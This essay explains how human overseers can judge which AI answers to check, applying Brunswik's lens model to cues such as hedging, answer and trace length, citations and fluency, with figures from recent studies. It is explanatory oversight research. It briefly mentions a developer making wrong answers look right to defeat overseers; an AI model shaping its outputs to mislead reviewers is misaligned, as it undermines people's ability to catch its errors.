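# How human overseers learn which surface cues predict AI error

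## What are surface cues, and how can we measure how well an overseer uses them?

An overseer is a person who decides whether to accept, check or reject what an AI system produces. The overseer may be a doctor reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients, a lawyer reviewing AI summaries of contracts or a programmer approving AI-written code. To check an answer properly, the overseer has to consult the evidence, for example by opening the cited source, running the code or redoing the sum. That takes time, and AI systems produce answers much faster than people can check them.

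An overseer with 200 answers to review in a day may have time to check only 40. The overseer must choose which 40 to check, and accept or reject the other 160 after a quick look. Before checking, the overseer has little to go on except how the answers look, such as how certain they sound, how long they are, and whether they cite sources. An overseer who knows how wrong answers tend to look different from right ones can use the 40 checks on answers that are more likely to be wrong, but if there is no such difference, choosing at random would work just as well.

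He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) document such a queue in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which follows a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before they go in) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read every line and found nothing to say. The company also did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, though He and colleagues warn that this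 measure misses many defects.

A surface cue is a feature of an answer that an overseer can see without checking the answer's content. Hedging, length, fluency and the presence of citations are all surface cues. The line between look and content can run through a single item: that an answer cites a court ruling is a surface cue, but whether the ruling exists and supports the claim is content, and only opening it will settle that. Working reviewers draw much the same line. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners how they review pull requests written by AI and by people. For AI-written changes, respondents put less weight on the author's track record and more on whether the change was small and whether an expert had prompted the AI. When it came to approval, though, 55.2% named their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence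 for AI-written code, against 28.5% for human-written code. (These are people's accounts of their own habits, which a full queue may bend.)

Cue validity is how strongly a cue is actually related to the answer being wrong. Cue use is how strongly the overseer's judgment depends on the cue, whether or not the cue is valid. People can rely heavily on a cue that has no validity. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, mentions an example from the detection of AI-written text, where readers take first-person pronouns as a sign of a human author, which is plausible but wrong.

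Suppose 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, so the base rate of error (the share of all the AI's answers that are wrong) is 10%. Suppose also that 40 answers are hedged, and 10 of those are wrong. The correlation between hedging and error is then only 0.25, but an overseer who checks the 40 hedged answers will find 10 errors, while one who checks 40 answers at random will find 4 on average. Checking only the hedged answers misses the other 10 errors, which are all in confident answers.

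A cue's validity depends on the base rate of errors in the queue being reviewed. Suppose the AI still hedges in half of its wrong answers and a sixth of its right ones, but now errs only 2% of the time. The correlation drops to about 0.12, and only about 6% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 25% when the AI erred 10% of the time. The base rate also makes plain accuracy a poor way to grade overseers. In the queue with 10% errors, an overseer who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time but catches no errors.

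Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat it as a behaviour and trust as a state of mind, because a person with little trust in a system may still accept its answers to save time. They also suspect that users take stylistic polish for reliability, which in the terms above is heavy use of a cue of doubtful validity. Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting right answers, and an overseer can avoid overreliance entirely by rejecting everything. Researchers have usually measured reliance by counting how often people accept the AI's answer or, to exclude cases where the person would have agreed anyway, how often people change their own first answer to match it. Neither count shows which features of the answers swayed the person or whether those features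 were related to error, but psychologists have an older tool that does.

### Brunswik's lens model

People judge how far away a tree is indirectly, from cues such as the size and clarity of its image on the retina, each of which is an imperfect guide to the distance. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, drew this process as a lens, with lines that fan out from the thing being judged to the cues and then converge on the person's judgment. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) give part of the credit to his colleague Fritz Heider, who had the idea of the lens before Brunswik tested it in experiments and quantified it.

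In 1955 Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to professional judgment. As Kaufmann and colleagues recount, Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots, and compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. Researchers in this tradition call this correlation achievement. A value of 1 means that the judgments track the truth perfectly, and 0 means that they don't track it at all. When the model is applied to AI oversight, the overseer judges whether an answer is wrong instead of estimating IQ, and the cues are hedging, length, fluency and citations instead of features of inkblot responses.

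What makes the model useful is a point that Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, put at the start of their review of five decades of such studies. The truth and the judgment are two separate functions of the same cues. With cues X₁ to Xₖ, one can write

truth = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ + e

judgment = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + u

where the a's are the weights that best predict the truth, the b's are the weights that best reproduce the person's judgments, and e and u are whatever the cues leave unexplained. Nothing forces the b's to resemble the a's.

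Poor achievement can therefore come from cues that have little to do with the truth, or from good cues that the person ignores or misreads. Laubrock makes this distinction and gives a clear example of misreading, in which language models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Simple classifiers using the words and short phrases in each text separated the two kinds well, so the texts contained useful cues. The models' own answers did not separate them, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A human overseer's low score alone would not show whether the cues were poor or the overseer used them badly.

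### The lens model equation

To measure an overseer, a researcher needs a set of answers whose correctness is known and the overseer's rating of how likely each one is to be wrong. The researcher codes every answer for the listed cues, such as length, number of hedging words and citations, then runs one regression that predicts from the cues whether an answer is wrong and another that predicts the overseer's ratings from the same cues. This takes a fair number of ratings. People in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected made 88 judgments each on average. The researcher infers the overseer's weights from the second regression instead of asking for them, because people may not weight cues the way they say they do. *Whose Alignment? (2026)*, which uses the lens model to compare language models with organizations, points to evidence that the weights in an organization's guidelines differ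 from those in its practitioners' decisions.

The two regressions yield four numbers, which combine as follows:

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

Re, or predictability, is the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues. It depends on the answers and the list of cues, and the overseer cannot affect it.

G, called matching, is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It reaches 1 when the overseer weighs the cues in the same proportions as the best formula. It falls below 0 when the overseer reads the cues backwards, for example by placing the most trust in the kind of answer that fails most often.

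Rs, or consistency, is the correlation between the overseer's ratings and the predictions of the regression that imitates them. A tired overseer who rates two similar-looking answers differently in the morning and the afternoon has a low Rs. An overseer who relies on information outside the listed cues also has a low Rs, even though that information may be useful.

C is the correlation between the two leftovers, e and u. For example, a pharmacist might read an AI answer about dosage that is fluent, confident and well cited, and mark it as suspect because the dose is impossible. The cues explain neither the error nor the pharmacist's suspicion. If such errors and suspicions often coincide, C rises above 0, reflecting the overseer's subject knowledge.

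Karelaia and Hogarth note that C also departs from 0 when the researcher has left a cue off the list, or when the person uses a cue in a way that a weighted sum can't represent, such as rightly suspecting both very short and very long answers. In the studies they collected, C averaged 0.13 when people had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. Overseers of AI have to find the cues themselves, so a positive C is weak evidence of content knowledge until the researcher has tried adding the obvious missing cues.

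The equation is purely statistical. If truth and judgment are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the part of the truth that the cues predict has a standard deviation of Re, and the leftover has √(1 − Re²). For the judgment, the values are Rs and √(1 − Rs²). Regression makes each leftover uncorrelated with the cues, so the correlation between truth and judgment has only two parts: the covariance of the two predictions, which is G × Re × Rs, and the covariance of the two leftovers, which is the rest.

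Suppose the cues predict error weakly (Re = 0.3). The overseer gives them nearly the right weights (G = 0.9), applies those weights fairly consistently (Rs = 0.8) and adds nothing beyond the cues (C = 0). Achievement is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216. If training made the weights and the consistency perfect, G and Rs would both be 1 and achievement would rise to 0.3, the maximum with these cues alone. The table adds two more hypothetical variations.

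| Made-up overseer | G | Re | Rs | C | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.216 |
| After perfect training on the cues | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Untrained, with some subject knowledge | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.330 |
| Untrained, with more telling cues | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.432 |

However well overseers are trained to read cues, their performance is limited by how well the cues predict AI error (Re). If Re is 0.3, a disappointing score after a training course is weak evidence about the quality of the course. An untrained overseer with cues twice as predictive does better than a perfectly trained one with the original cues.

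The overseer in the row with subject knowledge scores 0.330, above the ceiling of 0.3 for cues alone. If the same person were trained to follow the cues with perfect consistency, they could no longer act on that knowledge, as a pharmacist does when objecting to a dose. Rs would become 1 and the square root would become 0, so C would no longer contribute to achievement. Achievement would fall to 0.27, and even with perfect weights it would reach only 0.3.

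Karelaia and Hogarth also use two partial products. G × Rs measures the person's skill regardless of how hard the task is. The untrained overseer in the first row has a G × Rs of 0.72 and, with the same skill, would achieve about 0.65 in a queue where Re was 0.9, so a good judge can have a low achievement score. G × Re is the achievement of a program that applied the person's own weights with perfect consistency, here 0.27.

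Several of the method's weaknesses affect its use in studying AI oversight. Researchers usually estimate G from a separate regression for each person, and simulations in *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy* show that these estimates can be very inaccurate when the list of cues is incomplete or the cues interact. The paper proposes a hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's weights together. Ordinary linear regression is also designed for quantities that vary by degrees, but an AI's answer is often either right or wrong, and the overseer either accepts or rejects it. *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* compares several solutions, including logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and using people's confidence ratings to turn their yes-or-no judgments into a scale.

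Overseers also differ in caution. Two overseers may be equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones, yet one rejects 5 answers a day and the other 50. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong from right) separately from response bias (the readiness to call something wrong). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for human oversight. It complements the lens model well because it separates skill from caution, which a correlation mixes together, but it doesn't break the skill down into cues.

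### The lens model applied to AI

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), Schlicker, Baum and colleagues base their Trustworthiness Assessment Model on Brunswik's lens and on psychologist David Funder's related account of how people judge one another's personalities. In the model, nobody can observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, and cues connect it to the trustworthiness a person perceives. How well the two match depends on the relevance and availability of the cues the system provides, and on the person's detection and utilization of them. Relevance is close to cue validity, and utilization means giving a cue its proper weight.

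Oversight can also go wrong before the overseer weighs any cues, because a cue is unavailable or undetected. If a system computes how confident it is in each answer but doesn't display the figure, the cue is unavailable. Even the best possible formula based on what the overseer can see must then leave it out, so Re is lower than it could be. If the system displays the figure in pale grey in a corner and the overseer never notices it, the cue is available but undetected. Re doesn't change, but G falls because the overseer gives a useful cue no weight. A designer can fix the first problem by displaying the figure and the second by making it easier to see, without training the overseer.

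The model is mainly about trust in whole systems, and many of the cues that Schlicker and colleagues list, such as a company's logo or a certification label, are the same for every answer in the queue. These cues may help someone decide whether to use the system, but they can't help to choose which 40 answers to check. Schlicker and colleagues recognize that end users must also judge individual outputs. If the documentation gives an error rate of 5%, the user must still decide whether the output on the screen is one of the wrong ones. They presume that daily use lets people quickly adjust how they weight cues, but allow that habituation could also make people worse at it. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on which of these happens.

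Liao and Sundar (2022) ask in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* which cues a system should show. They call a cue warranted if it is truthful, relevant and calibrated. A cue is truthful if its creator does not intend it to deceive. It is relevant if it reflects something that makes the AI trustworthy, such as its ability. A polished design is not relevant in this sense, however strongly it sways people. A cue is calibrated if it leads its intended users to accurate judgments. One can test this by varying the quality of the underlying model and seeing whether people's trust rises and falls with it. In lens model terms, relevance depends only on how the cue relates to the truth, while calibration also depends on how people use the cue. The equation has no term for truthfulness, but a developer who tries to make wrong answers look right is trying to lower Re.

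Liao and Sundar also explain why people judge by appearance. They use a distinction from communication research between systematic processing, in which a person examines the content, and heuristic processing, in which a cue triggers a rule of thumb. People fall back on rules of thumb when they lack the ability or motivation to examine the content, and even an expert overseer is in that position with 200 answers to check and time for only 40. Some of these rules are unfounded, such as assuming that a system is capable because it explains itself, without reading the explanation. Others are based on experience and generally help. On this view, the aim is to give overseers better rules of thumb, since they will use some anyway.

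To guard against deception, Liao and Sundar recommend cues that take the creator substantial resources to produce, such as a record of successful audits. They draw on the idea from evolutionary psychology that such signals are harder to fake. The surface cues in a language model's answer don't meet this standard, because the model can produce a fluent or confident sentence as easily when it is false as when it is true. These cues can still be valid. A model may hedge more often where it errs more often, even if nobody designed the hedge as a signal, but we have to measure whether it does.

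## How well do hedging, length, fluency and citations predict AI error?

Researchers usually report how well a cue predicts error as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspect, judged by the cue alone, than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that right answers tend to look more suspect than wrong ones. Unlike a correlation, the AUROC doesn't change merely because errors become rarer, which makes it convenient for comparing studies. But to work out what share of the suspect-looking answers in a particular queue will be wrong, an overseer also needs the base rate of error.

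### Hedging

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied the hedges that models produce when nobody asks how sure they are. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run): gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B. Each question came in a complete version and in one that didn't name its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led referred to him only as "this chief". The models asked for the missing information on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. They gave about 1,170 answers across both versions, and 44% were wrong.

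Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so hedging was somewhat predictive of error. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC for predicting error from hedging was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

In the same data, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers (about 128 of 518) and 11.1% of their right ones (about 72 of 651), so the correlation between hedging and error is about 0.18. An overseer who called every hedged answer wrong and every other answer right would judge about 707 answers correctly (128 wrong ones and 579 right ones), or 60%. An overseer who trusted every answer would be right 56% of the time.

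Few people would use a system every day if it were wrong 44% of the time. Suppose the error rate fell to 5% and the models still hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Right answers would then outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, and most hedged answers would be right. This is only an illustration, since the models' hedging might well change as they improved.

| | 44% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
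|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 64% | 10% |
| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 40% | 4% |
| Correlation between hedging and error | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Correct verdicts from calling every hedged answer wrong | 60% | 86% |
| Correct verdicts from trusting everything | 56% | 95% |

At the lower error rate, about nine in ten hedged answers are right, and an overseer who rejects them all does worse than one who accepts every answer. In an example from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 had to choose a way to bring on a sneeze that won't come. It correctly picked looking into sunlight but said it was "not completely confident".

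Hedges still help a little in deciding what to check. In a queue of 200 answers with 10 errors, about 24 answers would contain a hedge. An overseer with time for 40 checks who checked those 24 and 16 others at random would find about 3 errors on average, compared with 2 from checking 40 at random.

In Sadi and colleagues' study, hedging was a weaker sign of error on questions that omitted their subject, although the models answered more of those questions wrong (52.0%, compared with 39.1% of complete questions). The missing subject should have made the models less sure of their answers, but they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of answers to incomplete questions named the subject the model had assumed or noted that something was missing. Correct answers to incomplete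 questions were hedged twice as often as correct answers to complete ones. These figures imply a correlation between hedging and error of about 0.20 on complete questions and 0.13 on incomplete ones.

These results depend on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might", but put "likely" in a middle category with plain statements, so some of the unhedged errors may have sounded a little cautious. Their two raters at first agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and rescoring the wording, but an overseer skimming a queue wouldn't have those definitions. The models also had instructions to answer concisely, which may have removed some hedges.

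Newer commercial models gave a still weaker result. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B on 1,365 questions about MRI physics and scanners, which the models answered in their own words. Across the 5,460 answers, words such as "maybe" and "possibly" predicted error no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50). The three commercial models got about 40% of the questions wrong and Llama 63%, so there were plenty of errors to predict. Another AI model graded the answers, but it agreed with a human grader on 90% of a sample, so grading mistakes are unlikely to have hidden a strong cue.

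Some studies find that hedging in a model's written explanations and reasoning predicts error. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) had models classify classroom talk and explain their choices, and found that words such as "might" and "could" were denser in the explanations of wrong choices. But longer texts contain more words of every kind, so a simple count of hedges can end up measuring length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's output on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The count predicted error with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after adjustment for length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) held length constant and still found denser hedging in wrong attempts at one set of puzzles, though not clearly at another.

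Hedging may be a weak cue because a model's wording doesn't follow its own confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They averaged these confidence estimates over all sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think". The average measures how confident that model tends to be when it uses the phrase, regardless of what the phrase would mean to a person.

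These averages differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, for new questions from the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 for other datasets. For GPT-5 the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but all its phrases went with nearly the same level of confidence, which left little room for error.

For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An overseer therefore has some reason to notice whether an answer is hedged, but little reason to treat "probably" and "possibly" differently. Even this may overstate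 how informative the hedging is, because the models were instructed to use such phrases when uncertain.

Better-worded hedges would also fail to flag the errors that a model makes confidently. Althoubi drew pairs of wrong answers to the same problem and checked how often they matched. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, they matched 38% of the time when the model answered without a separate reasoning step and 51% of the time when it reasoned first. A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer counts as confident by Liu and Cohan's measure, so a hedge that accurately reflected its confidence would not warn anyone of the error.

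### Length of the answer

Length has predicted error better than hedging, at least on short factual questions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of such questions and found that wrong answers tended to be longer, with an AUROC for length between 0.64 and 0.73. If we assume a typical AUROC of 0.69 and that the lengths of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, an overseer who checked the 40 longest answers in the queue with 10 errors among 200 answers would find about 4 errors, compared with 3 when starting with the hedged answers and 2 when choosing at random.

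*The Illusion of Progress* suggests that wrong answers are longer because models add context to keep a false statement coherent, and because one early mistake leads to others. The difference in length may also arise because the study counted refusals as errors, and a refusal usually takes more words than a name or a date.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error because they make more claims. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims contains an error about 10% of the time and an answer with 30 claims about 45% of the time. Putting many requests into one question also seems to lower accuracy. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked models for the same facts one at a time and as parts of a longer question. The models were less accurate on the longer questions,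 and accuracy fell for the facts requested later.

Short answers can be less reliable when the question contains a mistake. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) used questions with false premises, such as that milk protects against prostate cancer. Answers under 200 characters tended to be less accurate than answers of 400 to 800 characters, probably because correcting the premise takes more words.

When an overseer compares answers from different models, longer answers can instead be more accurate. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers to legal research questions were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Much of the extra text was headings, background and citation detail that the questions didn't require, so the more likely explanation is that the more capable models also happened to be wordier. GPT-5.5 was an exception, with the second-highest accuracy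 and one of the shortest average answers, about 990 words. An overseer who reviews answers from several models could learn to trust long answers more, when the difference in accuracy comes from which model wrote them.

### Length of the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a trace, before giving an answer. Trace length is a surface cue only if the overseer can see the trace or its length. When visible, it has given the strongest results of any cue here. *U-Space* (2026) found on four benchmarks that the median trace behind a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace behind a right one. The two groups still overlapped heavily, so many long traces led to right answers.

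Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, attributed the link between trace length and error to the training that turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They compared versions of Qwen2.5 before and after this training on ten datasets. Length predicted error with an average AUROC of 0.56 to 0.60 before the training and 0.62 to 0.79 after it. Harder problems lead to longer traces and more errors, but length still predicted error when the researchers controlled for difficulty.

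Althoubi disputes the role of training. On MATH-500, the AUROC for length was between 0.838 and 0.929 for all eight models tested, and it was highest for Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training. Althoubi instead points to answer format. Outputs vary widely in length on open-ended maths problems but much less on multiple-choice questions, which make up much of Devic and colleagues' material. In Althoubi's data, the AUROC for length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. This is good evidence that format matters, because the same models were tested on both, but it doesn't rule out that training also matters on multiple-choice questions.

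The link between length and error may also vary by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH-500 attempts into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its third and fourth shortest groups but only 44.4% in its longest. QwQ-32B declined less steeply, and its longest group was not its worst. Qwen3's accuracy was roughly flat, which fits poorly with Althoubi's finding that length predicted error well for two sizes of Qwen3 on the same problems. Different settings or model sizes could explain the conflict, but neither study resolves it.

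On very hard problems the relationship can reverse. In *KAIO*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three attempts at each of 44 maths problems that earlier leading models had consistently failed. GPT-5 used an average of 8,807 tokens (words or pieces of words) when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong, and Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 and 6,570. Most of the other models showed no detectable difference. The results for GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B were too strong for luck to be a likely explanation, even though one or two of 17 models could cross the usual threshold for statistical significance by luck.

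A quick answer to a problem at the limit of a model's ability may mean that the model has missed the difficulty. But Althoubi's eight models also include Qwen3-32B, and in that study its longer outputs were more often wrong. An overseer who had learned from ordinary maths problems to distrust Qwen3-32B's long traces would tend to check the wrong answers first on easier work, but the right answers first on the hardest problems.

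### Citations

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, considers whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. The last depends on things like the study's design and age. The article also reports results from SourceCheckup, an earlier test of medical answers, in which a working link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the answer, even when the model had retrieved documents before writing.

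In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations on 130 research questions. A program then extracted each claim with its citation and checked the link by fetching the cited page. A language model judged separately whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the results for six of the models.

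| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but fewer than half of the cited pages supported the claim. For this model, an overseer who checked only whether each link opened would learn nothing about whether the page supported the claim.

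Onweller and colleagues found that the providers whose models cited most had lower rates of support. They also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Throughout, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic, so checking for working, relevant links would not have revealed the decline.

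The scoring was strict, so the true rates of support may be higher. When uncertain, the judge marked a claim as unsupported. The program also attached a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a general remark could count against the model. Results from other audits vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across AI search and research systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports figures from two other benchmarks. In one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The questions and scoring differ too much to combine these figures into one general rate.

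An unsupported claim may still be true. To measure how well citations predict error, a researcher would have to compare how often cited and uncited claims are false. Onweller and colleagues looked only at cited claims. Their results show that overseers can't treat a citation as proof, but not whether a cited claim is more likely to be true than an uncited one.

### Fluency

There is little direct evidence on whether fluency predicts error. A good test would have people rate how smoothly answers read, then compare the ratings with whether the answers are correct. Among these studies, *The Illusion of Progress* comes closest because it measures perplexity, which researchers sometimes use as a rough stand-in for fluency. Perplexity is low when a model can easily predict each word of a text from the words before it.

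Answers with higher perplexity were more often wrong. When the prompt included example answers, perplexity predicted error with an AUROC between 0.758 and 0.826 for Llama and about 0.63 for Mistral. Without the examples, Mistral's AUROC ranged from 0.500 to 0.627. Answer length may again explain part of Llama's result, since its perplexity was strongly correlated with length (0.84). For Mistral, the correlation was negative (−0.42).

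These scores are weak evidence of how well an overseer could predict errors from fluency. An overseer can't see perplexity, and it differs from the fluency a reader perceives. A sentence with a rare drug name may read smoothly and still have high perplexity. Current models also write almost everything smoothly, so perceived fluency probably varies too little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

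The probability a model gives to its own words can even be misleading. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals, including the probability that the model gave to the words of its final answer. A higher probability counted in favour of the answer being right when Qwen3-8B's reasoning was switched off, but against it when reasoning was switched on.

Other stylistic features might be more useful than smoothness. In the study of classroom talk, explanations of right choices contained more words such as "therefore" and "because", which suggests that explicit logical links are associated with accuracy. But this is a difference in averages, so it doesn't show how well an overseer could use these words to tell whether an individual answer is right.

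### Differences between models, tasks and prompts

The same surface cue can be more useful for predicting error in one model than in another. Sadi and colleagues found that 60.8% of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers had no hedge, compared with 82.5% of Nemotron 3 Super's. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a measure that compares expressions of doubt in a trace with signs of self-checking, describes trace length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models.

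Changing the task can weaken a cue even when the model stays the same. Althoubi found that the AUROC for length fell by 0.079 to 0.220 in every model when the test moved from MATH-500 to four other benchmarks. Combining cues doesn't necessarily prevent this. The six-signal formula did slightly better than the best single signal when the test included the problems used to fit it, but gained nothing on the other four benchmarks. Devic and colleagues got better results with a simpler combination. They asked models to state their confidence and added it to trace length, with equal weight and no fitting. For the larger models, the sum beat either cue alone in 110 of 120 comparisons.

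That result also shows how much the prompt matters. When Devic and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, the answers predicted error about as well as trace length did. They therefore predicted it better than the unprompted hedges in Sadi and colleagues' study, though the models and questions were different. A prompt can also remove hedges. When Radau added a sentence naming the scanner to some of the MRI questions, the share of replies that hedged because the context was unclear fell from 1.7% to 0.07%.

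Length also depends on the prompt. Sadi and colleagues asked their five models medical questions with and without a phrase saying who was asking. Answers averaged 188 words for an anonymous user and about 260 to 270 for someone who claimed to be a patient, physician or researcher. An overseer who treated longer answers as more likely to be wrong would trust the same model less when users said who they were.

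The question can be a better guide to the risk of error than the look of the answer, so an overseer who sees only the answers misses useful information. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) analysed 369,837 questions put to GPT-4o and found that vague questions were more likely to produce false answers and clearly answerable ones less likely.

Few of these measurements cover the newest commercial models. Citation support has the broadest coverage, because Onweller and colleagues' audit included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For hedging, Radau's figures cover GPT-5.4 and two Claude 4.6 models, but only on MRI questions. Liu and Cohan studied GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they compared the models' wording with their confidence, not their errors. For length, GPT-5.5 appears only in a comparison between models, and the evidence on GPT-5's reasoning comes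 from 44 problems. Althoubi's high scores for length all come from open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

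## Which cues do people rely on before any training?

To measure how people use cues, researchers show them answers that differ in a particular cue and compare how much they believe or follow each version. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that most of these experiments vary one or two features at a time, while users of real chatbots see hedges, citations and long explanations together.

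### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Few participants knew enough to judge the exam answers on their content. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

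The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For an exam question, this confidence is the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For a trivia question, the researchers showed the model its own answer and recorded the probability it gave to "true" rather than "false".

The comparison produced two gaps. The calibration gap is about whether stated probabilities match actual success rates. To measure it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated probability and computes

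calibration error = Σ (share of all answers in the bin) × |average stated probability − share actually right|

If people give each answer in a group a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are, their calibration error for that group is 30 points. The calibration gap is the difference between the people's error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between their AUROCs, which measure how reliably right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones. Someone who says 55% for every answer, when 55% of the answers are right, has no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

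With the models' ordinary explanations, people's AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' was between 0.75 and 0.78. People were also worse calibrated than the models, and on the exam questions they mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. Suppose these scores held in the queue of 200 answers with 10 errors, and that the ratings of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of the same width. An overseer who checked the 40 answers they found least convincing would find about 3 errors, compared with about 5 in the 40 answers with the lowest internal confidence and 2 in 40 answers chosen at random.

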